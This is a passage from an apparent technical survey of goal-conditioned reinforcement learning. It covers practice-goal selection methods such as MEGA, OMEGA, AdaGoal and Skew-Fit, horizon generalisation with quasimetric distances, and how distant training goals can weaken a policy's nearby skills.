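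None of these methods creates training goals outside the region the data cover. Neither does the method of Lawson and colleagues, whose generated goals are outcomes that the recorded policies could reach in combination. Training on the left half of the table with recordings from the right requires outside knowledge, most directly a symmetry. If pushing works the same way on both sides, mirroring each recording produces a valid recording for the other side.

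Weltevrede and colleagues compared ways of using knowledge of a symmetry on their rotating arm. The usual way is to add the transformed recordings to the training dataset. They got better generalisation, with both IQL and CQL, by adding a consistency loss during policy training. This loss penalises the policy for acting differently in situations that the symmetry makes equivalent. They had predicted the improvement from their theory, in which getting the symmetry right matters more than getting the values right. The method requires a symmetry that holds in practice. A robot arm bolted to one side of a table cannot reach both halves equally well, so a mirrored recording may show a movement the arm cannot make.

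## Choosing which goals to practise

An agent that collects its own data can go to the unfamiliar half of the table, try goals there and learn from its failures. Which goals it should try depends on whether its designers know the whole test distribution p_test(g), only the range of goals that can occur, or nothing about the test.

With hindsight relabelling, an agent can use any recorded step to learn about any goal. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* that the goals an agent pursues matter only through the experience they add to its replay buffer. Choosing practice goals is thus a way to steer p_ach(g), the distribution of achieved goals in that buffer, where every state the agent has passed through counts as an achieved goal.

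### A known test distribution

The obvious choice is to practise goals drawn from p_test. This works for tasks like pushing a block across a table, where even clumsy attempts sometimes reach a test goal. It fails when the test goals are far from the start, because the chance of reaching one by luck falls exponentially with the number of steps. As Pitis and colleagues raised the height to which an agent using HER had to lift a box, the agent eventually could not learn the task in a reasonable time.

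They measure the mismatch between test goals and achieved goals with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p_test ‖ p_ach) = Σ_g p_test(g) · log( p_test(g) / p_ach(g) ).

This is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when the agent has never achieved some test goal. An infinite value gives no hint about what to practise next. Maximum entropy goal achievement (MEGA) therefore starts with a different objective, the entropy of the achieved goals:

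H(p_ach) = −Σ_g p_ach(g) · log p_ach(g).

Entropy is highest when p_ach is uniform, so maximising it pushes the agent outwards in all directions.

Finding the best practice goal exactly would require predicting where the agent will end up when it pursues each candidate. MEGA assumes that the agent reaches the candidate it pursues. Under that assumption, the goal with the lowest density in p_ach raises the entropy of p_ach fastest. The agent draws 100 candidates from its past achievements, discards those that are too hard according to its value function, and pursues the remaining one with the lowest density. Once there, it acts more randomly and sometimes reaches somewhere new.

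OMEGA, an extension of MEGA, brings the test goals back in. It steers p_ach towards the mixture

p_mix = α · p_test + (1 − α) · uniform over the goals achieved so far,

where α = 1 / max( b + D(p_test ‖ p_ach), 1 ).

In practice, the agent pursues a test goal with probability α and a MEGA goal otherwise. The experiments used b = −3.

Suppose a corridor has ten cells, the agent starts in cell 1, and the test goals are cells 9 and 10 with equal probability. While the agent has reached only cells 1 to 8, D is infinite and α is 0, so the mixture gives each of those eight cells 12.5%. Later the agent has reached all ten cells, but cells 9 and 10 each make up only 0.1% of its store. Now D = log(0.5 / 0.001) ≈ 6.2 and α ≈ 1 / (6.2 − 3) ≈ 0.31. Each test cell gets

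0.31 × 50% + 0.69 × 10% ≈ 22.4%,

and each of the other cells gets 6.9%.

Once each test cell makes up 1% of the store, D falls to about 3.9 and α reaches 1. The agent then practises only test goals, even though 98% of its experience lies elsewhere. α reaches 1 this early because of b. With b = 1, α would be about 0.20 at the same point and would reach 1 only if p_ach matched p_test exactly, which may never happen because the store keeps all the early attempts near the start.

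Pitis and colleagues tested both methods on two mazes, a lifting task and a task that requires stacking two blocks, none of which standard HER could solve. In one of the mazes, the best earlier method needed about 7.5 million steps to reach 90% success, and the new methods needed almost 100 times fewer. On the stacking task, MEGA's performance began to deteriorate after about 5 million steps because the agent kept choosing goals off the edge of the table. OMEGA remained stable because it shifts towards the test goals. Pitis and colleagues suggest that the broader experience should also help if the test distribution changes later, but they did not test this, so their results are evidence of faster learning for a known p_test but provide little evidence of robustness to a different one.

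### Practising one distant goal

Pitis and colleagues advise against pursuing goals that are still out of reach, but Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) got excellent results doing so in *A Single Goal is All You Need*. Their agent collected all its data while pursuing one hard goal, which was also the test goal. It learned without rewards, using contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two networks, φ and ψ, so that the product φ(s,a)·ψ(g) is high when state g tends to follow action a in state s and low when g comes from an unrelated part of the data.

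The tasks were putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins, inserting a peg into a hole and crossing a spiral maze. On the three robot tasks, a random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes. The single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg. On all four tasks, it did considerably better than the same algorithm practising a mix of human-designed easy, medium and hard goals.

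The learning algorithm explains much of the disagreement with the earlier advice. A standard actor-critic method with HER rarely reached the goal when it practised only that goal. Contrastive learning also lost its advantage when Liu and colleagues replaced the product of φ and ψ with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together as input.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the product matters. If φ(s,a) equals the average of ψ over the states that follow, the policy in effect maximises a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g), the similarity between the states it visits and the goal. At first, nearly every state looks similar to the goal. As the agent searches a region without finding the goal, training has to tell the region's states apart. Whatever they all share with ψ(g) doesn't help with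 this, so it shrinks, the region stops being attractive and the agent moves on. When the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal, so it can find its way back.

The proof that similarity declines covers a simplified case in which ψ(g) stays fixed, while the evidence for the trail after a success is experimental. A version with tables instead of neural networks explores in the same way, so the behaviour does not depend on how networks generalise. Neither result gives an upper bound on how long the search can take.

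There is much less evidence about other goals. Liu and colleagues updated the policy on many goals from the stored data, and performance fell when they used only the hard goal for these updates, so the policy must have learned something about the others. But they measured success only on the hard goal. In their closest test of a shift, they moved the object by up to 5 cm along each axis, either at the start of an episode or partway through. This tested unfamiliar states with a familiar goal, and the single-goal policies beat the multi-goal ones in three of four comparisons. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent in a maze an impossible goal, it headed towards the goal and got stuck, leaving a fair part of the maze unexplored. Single-goal training is therefore a strong option when the test consists of one known, reachable goal, but we don't know how well it prepares a policy for a range of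 goals.

### A known range of test goals

Designers often know which goals could occur but not how often they will. Practising them uniformly is a natural default, and the theorem on uniform data described earlier supports it. Uniform practice wastes much of the training when the agent can reach only a small part of the designers' range of goals.

Tarbouriech, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, propose a selection rule called AdaGoal for this case. For each goal, the agent keeps an optimistic estimate of the number of steps from the start, dist(g), and an upper limit on the error of that estimate, err(g). It practises

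g = argmax err(g), subject to dist(g) ≤ L,

where L is the greatest distance that matters to the designers. Easy goals have small errors because the agent has already reached them many times. Hopeless goals drop out as their estimated distance rises above L. Practice ends when every remaining error is below a chosen accuracy ε.

In an environment with S states and A actions, AdaGoal needs on the order of L³SA/ε² steps when ε is small, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. The corresponding bound for uniform practice is S times larger. The proof requires that the agent can return to the start at any time. Otherwise, some environments require exponentially more steps.

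They also tested a version for neural networks on two simulated robot tasks, pushing a block and picking one up. This version trains three value networks, draws 1,000 candidate goals and chooses among them with probability proportional to how much the networks' estimates differ. The test goals lay within 0.15 metres of the table's centre in each horizontal direction. For pushing, the training range was ten times as wide in both directions, so only 1% of uniformly drawn goals fell in the test area. For picking up, the range was five times as wide, so 4% did.

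Choosing goals by disagreement beat uniform practice even when the training and test ranges were the same, and the advantage was especially clear when the training range was too wide. The test goals always lay inside the training range, so the experiment measures how well the method avoids wasted practice and does not show whether the policy can reach goals it never trained on. The neural version also drops the limit on distance, so the theorem does not apply to it.

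### Practising where the agent loses most

Another approach is to prepare for the worst distribution within the known range. Minimax-regret training does this by concentrating on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied it in randomly generated levels, such as the mazes with cheese described earlier. The regret of policy π in level θ is

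regret(π,θ) = max_π' V(π',θ) − V(π,θ),

where V is the expected return. The training objective is

min_π max_Λ regret(π,Λ),

where Λ is any distribution over levels. An adversary looks for levels with high regret and the agent trains on them, which lowers its regret there and sends the adversary elsewhere.

They prove that a policy whose worst regret is within ε of the minimum has an expected return within ε of the best possible under every test distribution over the same levels. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy could act optimally in all of them, so the smallest possible worst regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε in each level, and at most ε in any weighted average of levels. Ordinary training limits only the average loss over the training distribution, so a mouse that always runs to the corner can still have a low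 average loss when other cheese positions are rare.

The same argument works if each "level" is a pair of start and goal, since a goal-conditioned policy observes both. The guarantee then covers any change in how often the pairs occur, but not pairs outside the training range. Regret also helps when some goals are impossible. Even the best policy cannot reach an impossible goal, so the regret is zero and the adversary has no reason to choose it. An adversary that looked for low returns would choose it constantly.

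In practice, the guarantee depends on finding the high-regret levels and on having correct rewards in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds where a misleading goal usually coincides with the true one. They varied the share of training levels where the two goals conflict between 0.001% and 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, and tested on levels where they conflict. Ordinary training on random levels succeeded only when the share reached about 10% in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. In one of the first two, where the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The strongest method kept a collection of high-regret levels, edited them to make new ones and calculated the exact best return for each. It succeeded at every nonzero share they tried.

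Outside a grid world, researchers usually can't calculate the best possible return, so they substitute the highest return the agent has achieved in the level, which can be far too low. This caused a failure in a world where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. In levels with only 3 chests, the agent seldom earned a high return by chance, so the estimated regret stayed low and the adversary neglected these levels. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when the important levels were too rare for the adversary to find. When there were none, editing helped only if the edits could create them.

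### No knowledge of the test goals

If designers know nothing about the test, a reasonable aim is to reach every state that the environment allows. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2020), in *Skew-Fit*, express this as maximising the mutual information between goals G and final states S:

I(S;G) = H(G) − H(G|S).

The first term rewards diverse goals, and the second penalises uncertainty about which goal the agent was pursuing, given where it ended up. An agent that wanders everywhere but ignores its goals scores badly on the second term.

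The most diverse choice would be a uniform distribution over valid states, but the agent does not know which states are valid. If goals are camera images, for instance, almost every possible array of pixels shows nothing that the robot could ever see. Skew-Fit gets round this by working only with states the agent has visited. It fits a generative model q to them and resamples each state with a weight of

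w(s) = q(s)^k, with −1 ≤ k < 0,

so that rare states count for more. It then fits a new model to the resampled states, draws practice goals from it and repeats the process with the new data. If one state makes up 90% of the visits and another 10%, k = −1 changes the proportions to 50/50 and k = −0.5 changes them to 75/25. The milder setting makes slower progress but is less sensitive to errors in q.

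Practising rare goals sends the agent back to states it has seldom reached, where its exploration can produce new states for the next round. Reweighting a fixed dataset could never add a missing state. Pong and colleagues prove that the goals converge to a uniform distribution over valid states if the agent has some chance of visiting every valid state, the states it reaches are at least as diverse as its goals, and q tends to assign higher probability to more common states. The proof also assumes unlimited samples in each round. With this method, a real robot learned to open a door from camera images in about five hours, with no hand-designed reward.

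MEGA can also run without p_test, and it concentrates more heavily on goals at the edge of what the agent has achieved. Pitis and colleagues also implemented a sampler that, like Skew-Fit, spreads goals almost uniformly over past achievements. It explored more slowly than MEGA because most of its goals lay in familiar territory. Both approaches still rely on random actions for the final step into new territory. Wu and Chen (2024) criticise this reliance in *Goal Exploration via Adaptive Skill Distribution for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their method instead learns which multi-step skills spread the agent out most in its current surroundings. They report that these learned preferences also help in unseen tasks with a similar local layout.

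Visiting a state once does not mean that the agent can return to it on request. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, make this criticism of MEGA, and add that it is prone to forgetting old skills and limits its goals to those already in its store. Their method, SVGG, measures progress by success coverage, the average success rate over all valid goals. It samples goals from

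p_goals(g) ∝ p_skills(g) · p_valid(g).

SVGG chooses practice goals from a distribution that combines two factors. The first comes from a network that predicts success, and favours goals whose outcome is uncertain. The second comes from a model of which goals are valid, trained on the states reached so far. SVGG represents the distribution as a set of candidate goals that move towards promising areas while repelling each other, so they spread out when the agent has mastered everything nearby. If the environment changes and familiar goals become hard again, their predicted success falls and the agent returns to practise them. SVGG achieved better success coverage than earlier methods on hard exploration problems, although only in goal spaces of moderate size.

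### The price of a badly chosen goal space

Favouring rare goals has a serious weakness, because a goal can be rare simply because it is nearly impossible to reach. Tarbouriech and colleagues showed this in a grid world with 52 states, four of them in a second room that the agent could enter from the start with a probability of 0.001 per attempt. Over 1,000 episodes, uniform selection and selection by rarity, a tabular counterpart of Skew-Fit, both kept choosing goals in that room. AdaGoal stopped choosing them and practised the most distant reachable states instead. The agent is then unprepared if the test includes a goal in the second room, so setting the limit L involves deciding which failures are acceptable.

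Wasted practice is also a problem with fixed data. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, mentioned earlier for its alternative to uniform sampling, studies agents whose tasks are reward functions of the form

R_z(s) = φ(s)·z,

where φ(s) is a learned description of the state with d numbers and z is a direction in the same d-dimensional space. The usual practice is to draw z uniformly from all directions. The expected return of a policy is then ψ^π·z, where ψ^π is the discounted sum of φ along its path. The paper proves that the variance of returns across policies, averaged over random tasks, is

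(1/d) · Σ_i λ_i,

where the λ_i measure how much the achievable ψ^π vary in each direction. If behaviour varies in only five directions, with λ = 1 in each, the average is 0.1 for d = 50 and 0.005 for d = 1,000. Most random tasks barely distinguish good policies from bad ones, and noise swamps the difference.

*Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* instead takes a random stretch of a recording, sums discounted φ along it, scales the result to length 1 and uses it as z. A model fitted to many such directions then supplies the training tasks. In simulated walking and running, this improved performance in 13 of 15 comparisons and by 20% on average. The advantage grew with d, and mixing in uniform tasks usually made results worse. The test tasks, such as walking, running and flipping, were also plausible movements for the simulated bodies, so part of the gain probably comes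 from making the training tasks more like the test tasks. Useful behaviour that is rare in the recordings would still get too little practice.

Even methods that need no p_test depend on someone choosing a suitable way to describe goals. Pitis and colleagues suspect that much of MEGA's success comes from goal spaces of a few relevant numbers, such as block positions. The choice of coordinates also matters, because a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates may be uneven in another. If an agent describes goals on a round table by direction and distance from the centre, sampling both uniformly puts half of its practice goals within half the radius of the centre, which is only a quarter of the table's area.

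## Training on near goals and testing on distant ones

Agents usually master nearby goals first, but at test a robot that has practised only short walks may have to cross a building. Its designers can train it on near goals alone and choose a network whose structure lets it generalise to longer distances. Alternatively, they can relabel recordings with distant goals so that the policy encounters such goals in training. Research from October 2026 shows that relabelling can make a policy worse at reaching even nearby goals, although it requires almost no extra work and seems safer.

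### Horizon generalisation and planning invariance

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, define what it means for a skill to carry over from near goals to distant ones. They measure distance with a quasimetric d(s,g), which is zero from a state to itself, positive otherwise, and obeys the triangle inequality

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

for every intermediate state w. Unlike an ordinary distance, a quasimetric can differ between the way there and the way back, as travel time does on a steep hill. A policy has horizon generalisation if being optimal for every start-goal pair with d(s,g) < c makes it optimal for all pairs, however far apart.

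They connect this to a second property, planning invariance. Suppose a planner takes a state and a goal and returns a waypoint w = Plan(s,g). A policy is invariant under that planner if

π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w).

Such a policy takes the same next step whether its goal is the far side of the building or the door on the way there. Myers and colleagues check this by comparing success with and without waypoints. If waypoints bring no improvement, the policy is at least roughly invariant. That alone does not make it good, because waypoints also make no difference to a policy that ignores its goal and acts at random.

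The policies in their theorems are quasimetric policies, which choose the action that minimises d(s,a,g), the distance to the goal after taking action a. The distance they use is the successor distance,

d(s,g) = min_π log( p_π(g|g) / p_π(g|s) ),

where p_π(g|s) is the discounted frequency with which policy π visits g when it starts from s. In a deterministic environment this is just the length of the shortest route in steps, multiplied by log(1/γ). With γ = 0.9, a goal 10 steps away is at distance 1.05.

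### Why each step of the proof doubles the radius

The proof is by induction. Suppose a quasimetric policy is optimal for all pairs closer than c, and take a goal g that is further than c but closer than 2c. Somewhere near the middle of a shortest route lies a waypoint w that is closer than c to the start, with

d(s,g) = d(s,w) + d(w,g).

The term d(w,g) does not depend on the agent's next action, so an action that gets the agent to w as fast as possible also minimises its distance to g. The policy already acts optimally towards w, so its first step towards g is optimal too. After that step the agent is closer to g, and the same reasoning applies at each later step until it arrives.

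The policy is now optimal for all pairs closer than 2c. Using 2c as the new starting radius extends this to 4c, and n rounds extend it to c · 2ⁿ. If c is 10 steps, seven rounds cover goals up to 1,280 steps away.

All of this assumes that the policy reaches near goals optimally *from every state*. A robot that has never practised in the east wing has not mastered short trips there, so the induction does not extend to that wing. Horizon generalisation therefore applies to new pairs of familiar states. It does not help with the goals outside the data that caused so much trouble for offline methods, and in practice it requires training data that cover the whole space.

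Generalizing from near goals to distant ones also requires planning invariance. Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is optimal for goals up to H steps away but takes a bad action for one goal at H + 1 steps, which shows that optimal behaviour on near goals does not guarantee it on more distant ones.

The proof also requires distances to add up along a route, which the triangle inequality alone doesn't ensure. For example, the true number of steps to a goal, capped at 10, still obeys the triangle inequality and ranks actions correctly for nearby goals. But if the goal is 20 steps away, every action leaves the agent at a capped distance of 10, so minimising this distance doesn't favour any action. The exact successor distance doesn't have this problem in a deterministic environment, but a network that approximates it might.

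### How success falls with distance

Learned policies make mistakes, so they are unlikely to satisfy the theorem exactly. Myers and colleagues describe partial horizon generalisation with a factor η, the fraction of its success rate that a policy keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. If the success rate is 100% at distance c and η is constant, the success rate after n doublings is ηⁿ.

| Doublings | Distance | Success with η = 0.8 | Success with η = 0.5 |
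| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2c | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 4c | 64% | 25% |
| 3 | 8c | 51% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1,024c | 11% | 0.1% |

They also add up the success rate over all distances, in units of c, and call the total the policy's reach. In the worst case, where success drops to the next level as soon as the distance passes c, 2c and so on,

reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η / (1 − 2η) if η < 0.5,

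and infinity if η ≥ 0.5. The reach is 1.125 for η = 0.1 and 3 for η = 0.4. At η = 0.5, each doubling halves the success rate but also doubles the range of distances, so every new range adds the same amount and the total grows forever.

A policy with η = 0.5 has infinite reach, but it reaches a goal 1,024 times further away than its training goals only about once in a thousand attempts. ηⁿ is therefore a more useful measure than reach for anyone who needs the policy to reach a particular distant goal.

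### Measurements in mazes and on simulated robots

The first experiment used a small maze and tables instead of neural networks. Myers and colleagues recorded 3,000 random walks of 50 steps each. Only 14% of start-goal pairs occurred together in any recording, so most test pairs were new. One policy followed distances estimated directly from the recordings. Another followed the same estimates after repeated path relaxation,

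d(s,g) ← min_w [ d(s,w) + d(w,g) ],

which replaces a distance whenever a route through some waypoint is shorter. Relaxation made horizon generalisation almost perfect, and adding a planner then brought no further improvement. This is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because the procedure closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths.

A neural network cannot relax every triple of states, but its structure can guarantee the triangle inequality before training starts. The metric residual network (MRN) in their experiments turns s and g into lists of numbers x and y, splits each list into N groups, and computes

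d(s,g) = (1/N) · Σ_k [ max_m max(0, x_km − y_km) + ‖x_k − y_k‖ ].

The first term makes the distance depend on direction. If x is 3 and y is 1, it contributes 2 in one direction and 0 in the other.

On the same maze, η varied across contrastive methods with different networks and losses. It was about 0.8 for CMD-1, which uses an MRN, and near 0.5 for versions of contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) that use the ordinary straight-line distance between learned representations. A CRL version with an unconstrained network did worse. Methods that gained less from a planner tended to keep more of their success at longer distances, as expected from the theory. The random policy was the exception, since it fails at near goals as well.

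They then trained a simulated four-legged ant on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on goals up to 30 metres away. Some success carried over to the longer distances. The amount depended on both the learning algorithm and the network, and no method generalised perfectly. They also trained agents on goals within 10 metres in a larger ant maze with a winding corridor and with a simulated humanoid, and they report η directly for both.

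| Environment | Distances compared | η for CMD-1 | η for CRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant maze | 5 m and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ant maze | 15 m and 30 m | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Ant maze | 25 m and 50 m | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid | 5 m and 10 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid | 15 m and 30 m | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Humanoid | 25 m and 50 m | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The comparison of 5 and 10 metres doesn't test generalisation because both distances are within the training range. Outside that range, the quasimetric network has a large advantage in the ant maze at 15 to 30 metres, but only a modest one for the humanoid. In both environments η falls steeply with distance, so the table of doublings, which uses a constant η, is too optimistic, and a high value at one distance can't be extrapolated to longer ones. η is also a ratio, so a value of 0.93 means that the agent was 93% as successful at 30 metres as at 15,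 whatever its success at 15 was.

In principle, temporal-difference learning should make all this unnecessary, since with a table and unlimited data it eventually achieves horizon generalisation. With networks and finite data, this may take a long time. In a long S-shaped maze, the contrastive method that generalised better to distant goals also had a lower Bellman error (the mismatch between a state's value and the value of the state that follows), although neither method trained on this error. Myers and colleagues suggest that a suitable network could help temporal-difference methods converge faster.

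### A quasimetric network still has to learn the right distances

Later results make it clear that the network's structure is only part of the solution. QRL, the distance-learning method from the *OGBench* comparison described earlier, trains a quasimetric network by solving

maximise E[ d(s,g) ], subject to d(s,s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

Because of the triangle inequality, the distance between two states can't exceed the number of recorded steps that connect them. Maximising the distances raises them to that limit, which rules out capped distances like the one above. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) explain in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* that the result equals the true shortest distance if the data cover enough steps and pairs. With sparser data, the network has to extrapolate how distances change along unrecorded movements.

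The paper's own method, ReQRL, uses the data to estimate which places the agent could reach within several steps and where the walls are, then constrains the distances with both estimates. In the largest standard ant maze, after training on long recordings, QRL reached 0% of goals, EikHiQRL (which assumes the agent can move equally fast in every direction) reached 56%, and ReQRL reached 77%. All three use the same type of quasimetric network. EikHiQRL and ReQRL also steer towards intermediate waypoints, but QRL does not, so the gap between 56% and 77% is the fairer measure of what better distances contribute. A fully planning-invariant policy would not need the waypoints.

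Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test of distance in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They trained on ant recordings only 4 metres long and tested in mazes of increasing size, the largest of which takes up to 4,000 steps to cross. In that maze, their method, multistep quasimetric estimation (MQE), was the only one of four to have any success. One of the three methods that failed also used a quasimetric network.

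MQE takes a state k steps later in the same recording and trains the network towards

d(s_t, a_t, g) ≈ d(s_{t+k}, g) + k · log(1/γ).

The choice of k was critical. In a large humanoid maze, the success rate was 0% when k was always 1 and 1.7% when k was always 50. Drawing k from a mixture of single steps and longer jumps of varying length raised it to 26.5%. Single steps keep neighbouring distances consistent, and the long jumps spread information across the maze quickly.

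Randomness is another difficulty. QRL's constraint assumes that the agent can always repeat a recorded step at a cost of 1, so a lucky jump distorts its distances much as it biases hindsight relabelling. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) reports that earlier quasimetric methods fail in random environments or on data from poor policies, and proposes a way to learn from such data. MQE builds on the same ideas. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) notes that MQE can still perform poorly when its quasimetric assumptions do not suit the problem.

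### Distant training goals can damage nearby skills

Most offline methods relabel with distant goals rather than rely on a quasimetric, since a policy trained only on near goals would face unfamiliar inputs at test. Researchers have long known that distant goals are hard to learn. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) attributes the poor scaling of offline methods to a "curse of horizon" in both value learning and policy learning. Discounting is part of the problem. If reaching a goal earns 1 and γ = 0.99, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away but by only 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away, and errors in the value network easily hide a difference that small. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, and Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned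 RL*, both start from this problem.

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, asked whether distant training goals also affect how well a policy reaches near ones. Ordinary benchmarks can't answer this, because a distant test goal is harder whatever the policy trained on. They therefore separated three horizons: the distance of the relabelled goals in training, the distance of the goals the policy receives at test, and the length of the whole task. At test, an oracle planner gave the policy a series of perfect subgoals, each a fixed number of steps ahead, so the policy never had to aim at a distant goal. If the policy's success changes with the training horizon while the tasks and subgoals stay the same, the training goals must have changed the policy itself.

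The tests used four simulated manipulation environments. Three involve moving two, three or four cubes, and the fourth mixes several kinds of object. Zhou and colleagues varied the training goals in three ways. They drew goals from later in the recording with increasing weight on distant states, drew them uniformly up to a maximum distance, and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of them with unrelated states from the dataset.

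Behavioural cloning deteriorated severely as the training goals moved further away, even though the subgoals at test were always close. Policies that also learned from a value function deteriorated much less, though how much less depended on how they used the values and what kind of action distribution they could represent. Some policies still performed well when the training distribution included distant goals but favoured near ones, while unrelated goals hurt every method.

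### Why a distant goal says little about the next action

Zhou and colleagues explain the damage with the mutual information between action and goal, I(A;G|S), which measures how much knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the recorded action once the state is known. If a Markov policy collected the data, so that each action depended only on the current state, an action can affect the distant future only through the nearer future. It follows that

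I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t) ≥ I(A_t; S_{t+k′} | S_t) whenever k′ > k.

Information about the first action strictly decreases when different first actions lead to the same later state. Suppose recordings show an arm moving three cubes to their places in random order. A state shortly after the start shows which cube the arm went for first, which is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information. The final arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it does not show which cube came first. It also does not show corrected mistakes, such as a cube that the arm dropped and picked up again.

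Some distant goals are still informative about which action to take. If a corridor forks and the branches never meet again, an agent at the fork must turn left to reach any goal in the left branch, whether the goal is 10 steps past the fork or 1,000.

They also derive a limit on how far the ideal trained policy π* can depart from β, the average behaviour in the data when the goal is unknown:

E[ TV(π*, β)² ] ≤ E[ Δ_Q² ] / (8α²) + I(A;G|S).

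TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical action distributions and 1 for distributions with no actions in common. Δ_Q is the difference in value between the best and worst recorded actions, and α sets how closely the policy must stick to the data. Cloning doesn't use values, so only the information term remains. If that term is 0.02, the typical distance between the policy and goal-blind behaviour is at most √0.02 ≈ 0.14. A value function adds another source of information about the goal, which would explain why value-based policies were more robust, though Δ_Q also shrinks as goals get farther away.

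This theory does not fully explain the experiment. It shows that a policy trained on distant goals should depend less on the goal *on average*, but a perfect learner could ignore distant goals and still follow near ones. The worse performance on near goals must come from how a real network shares its parameters between near and distant goals.

Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly a policy's action responds to small changes in the state and in the goal, then computed the goal's share of the total response. As the training horizon grew, this share fell at every goal distance, including short ones. Mixing in unrelated goals had the same effect. The networks had evidently learned solutions that depend mostly on the state. As Zhou and colleagues note, this sensitivity is a local property of the network and doesn't measure mutual information directly.

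The low information in distant examples may not explain the whole decline. A simpler cause, a shortage of near examples, probably contributes too. If goals are drawn uniformly from the next 1,000 steps, only 1% of training examples have a goal within 10 steps. If the chance of each further step instead shrinks by a factor of 0.99, 9.6% do. The shortage is unlikely to explain the whole decline either, because replacing a quarter of the goals with unrelated ones, as in the earlier experiments, removes only a quarter of the near ones. Those experiments don't show how much each cause matters.

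### Sobolev bootstrapping

The proposed remedy builds on subgoal advantage-weighted policy bootstrapping (SAW), which Zhou and Kao introduced in 2025. SAW first trains a teacher policy π_sub only on nearby goals. It then trains the full policy to act towards a distant goal g as the teacher acts towards a waypoint w along the way, giving more weight to waypoints that make good progress. In effect, SAW trains the policy to be planning invariant, whereas a quasimetric policy gets this property from the structure of its distances.

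Sobolev bootstrapping also makes the student respond to the state in the same way as the teacher, by adding the loss

E[ exp( A(s,w,g) ) · ‖ ∂π(a|s,g)/∂s − ∂π_sub(a|s,w)/∂s ‖² ],

where A(s,w,g) = V(w,g) − V(s,g) measures the progress that the waypoint represents. The derivatives describe which parts of the state influence the action. A teacher that is reaching for the red cube should react if the red cube moves and hardly react if the blue one does, and the student learns this pattern along with the action itself. The loss does not compare derivatives with respect to the goal, because teacher and student receive different goals.

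Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 16 *OGBench* environments with five goals each. The averages below, in percent, come from their published scores for the individual environments.

| Environments | Cloning | GCIQL | SAW | SAW with Sobolev loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point mazes (3) | 13.0 | 29.0 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| Ant mazes (3) | 17.7 | 35.0 | 86.7 | 92.3 |
| Humanoid mazes (3) | 3.0 | 9.7 | 56.3 | 62.0 |
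| Cubes (4) | 2.0 | 27.8 | 29.0 | 44.0 |
| Mixed objects (1) | 5.0 | 51.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 |
| Button puzzles (2) | 1.0 | 60.5 | 17.5 | 28.0 |
| All 16 | 7.3 | 31.5 | 55.8 | 63.8 |

The Sobolev loss raised SAW's score in 13 environments, left one unchanged and lowered two slightly. The gain averaged 13 points on the seven manipulation tasks and 4 points in the nine mazes. With three cubes, success rose from 4% to 30%, but with four it reached only 3%. On the smaller button puzzle, the method scored 15%, while GCIQL, ordinary goal-conditioned Q-learning, scored 95%.

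The change is clearest in a test with distractors, where policies trained with several cubes had to move just one while the others lay nearby. SAW succeeded 18% of the time with three cubes and 2% with four. Adding the Sobolev loss raised these rates to 74% and 35%. The policies also became more sensitive to their goals, although the loss constrains only their response to the state.

Zhou and colleagues tested other explanations for the improvement. The teacher was a smaller network than the student, which might have helped by itself. When both networks were the same size, the results on cubes were much the same, but success in the largest ant maze fell from 87% to 80%, and the advantage over SAW in the largest humanoid maze disappeared. Part of the improvement in mazes therefore comes from the smaller teacher. Penalising all sensitivity to the state achieved at most 5% success on three cubes,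 so the policy needs to learn *which* parts of the state matter.

The remedy is less reliable with other methods. When it was added to RIS, which generates its own subgoals, it improved results in all nine mazes but lowered success with a single cube from 81% to 59%, and it did not help with three or four cubes. It also takes about 1.6 to 3.8 times as long to train as SAW. The results are good evidence that a policy's sensitivity affects its performance, but weaker evidence that low mutual information causes the problem, because learning from a competent teacher's derivatives might help for other reasons.

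### When distant goals help

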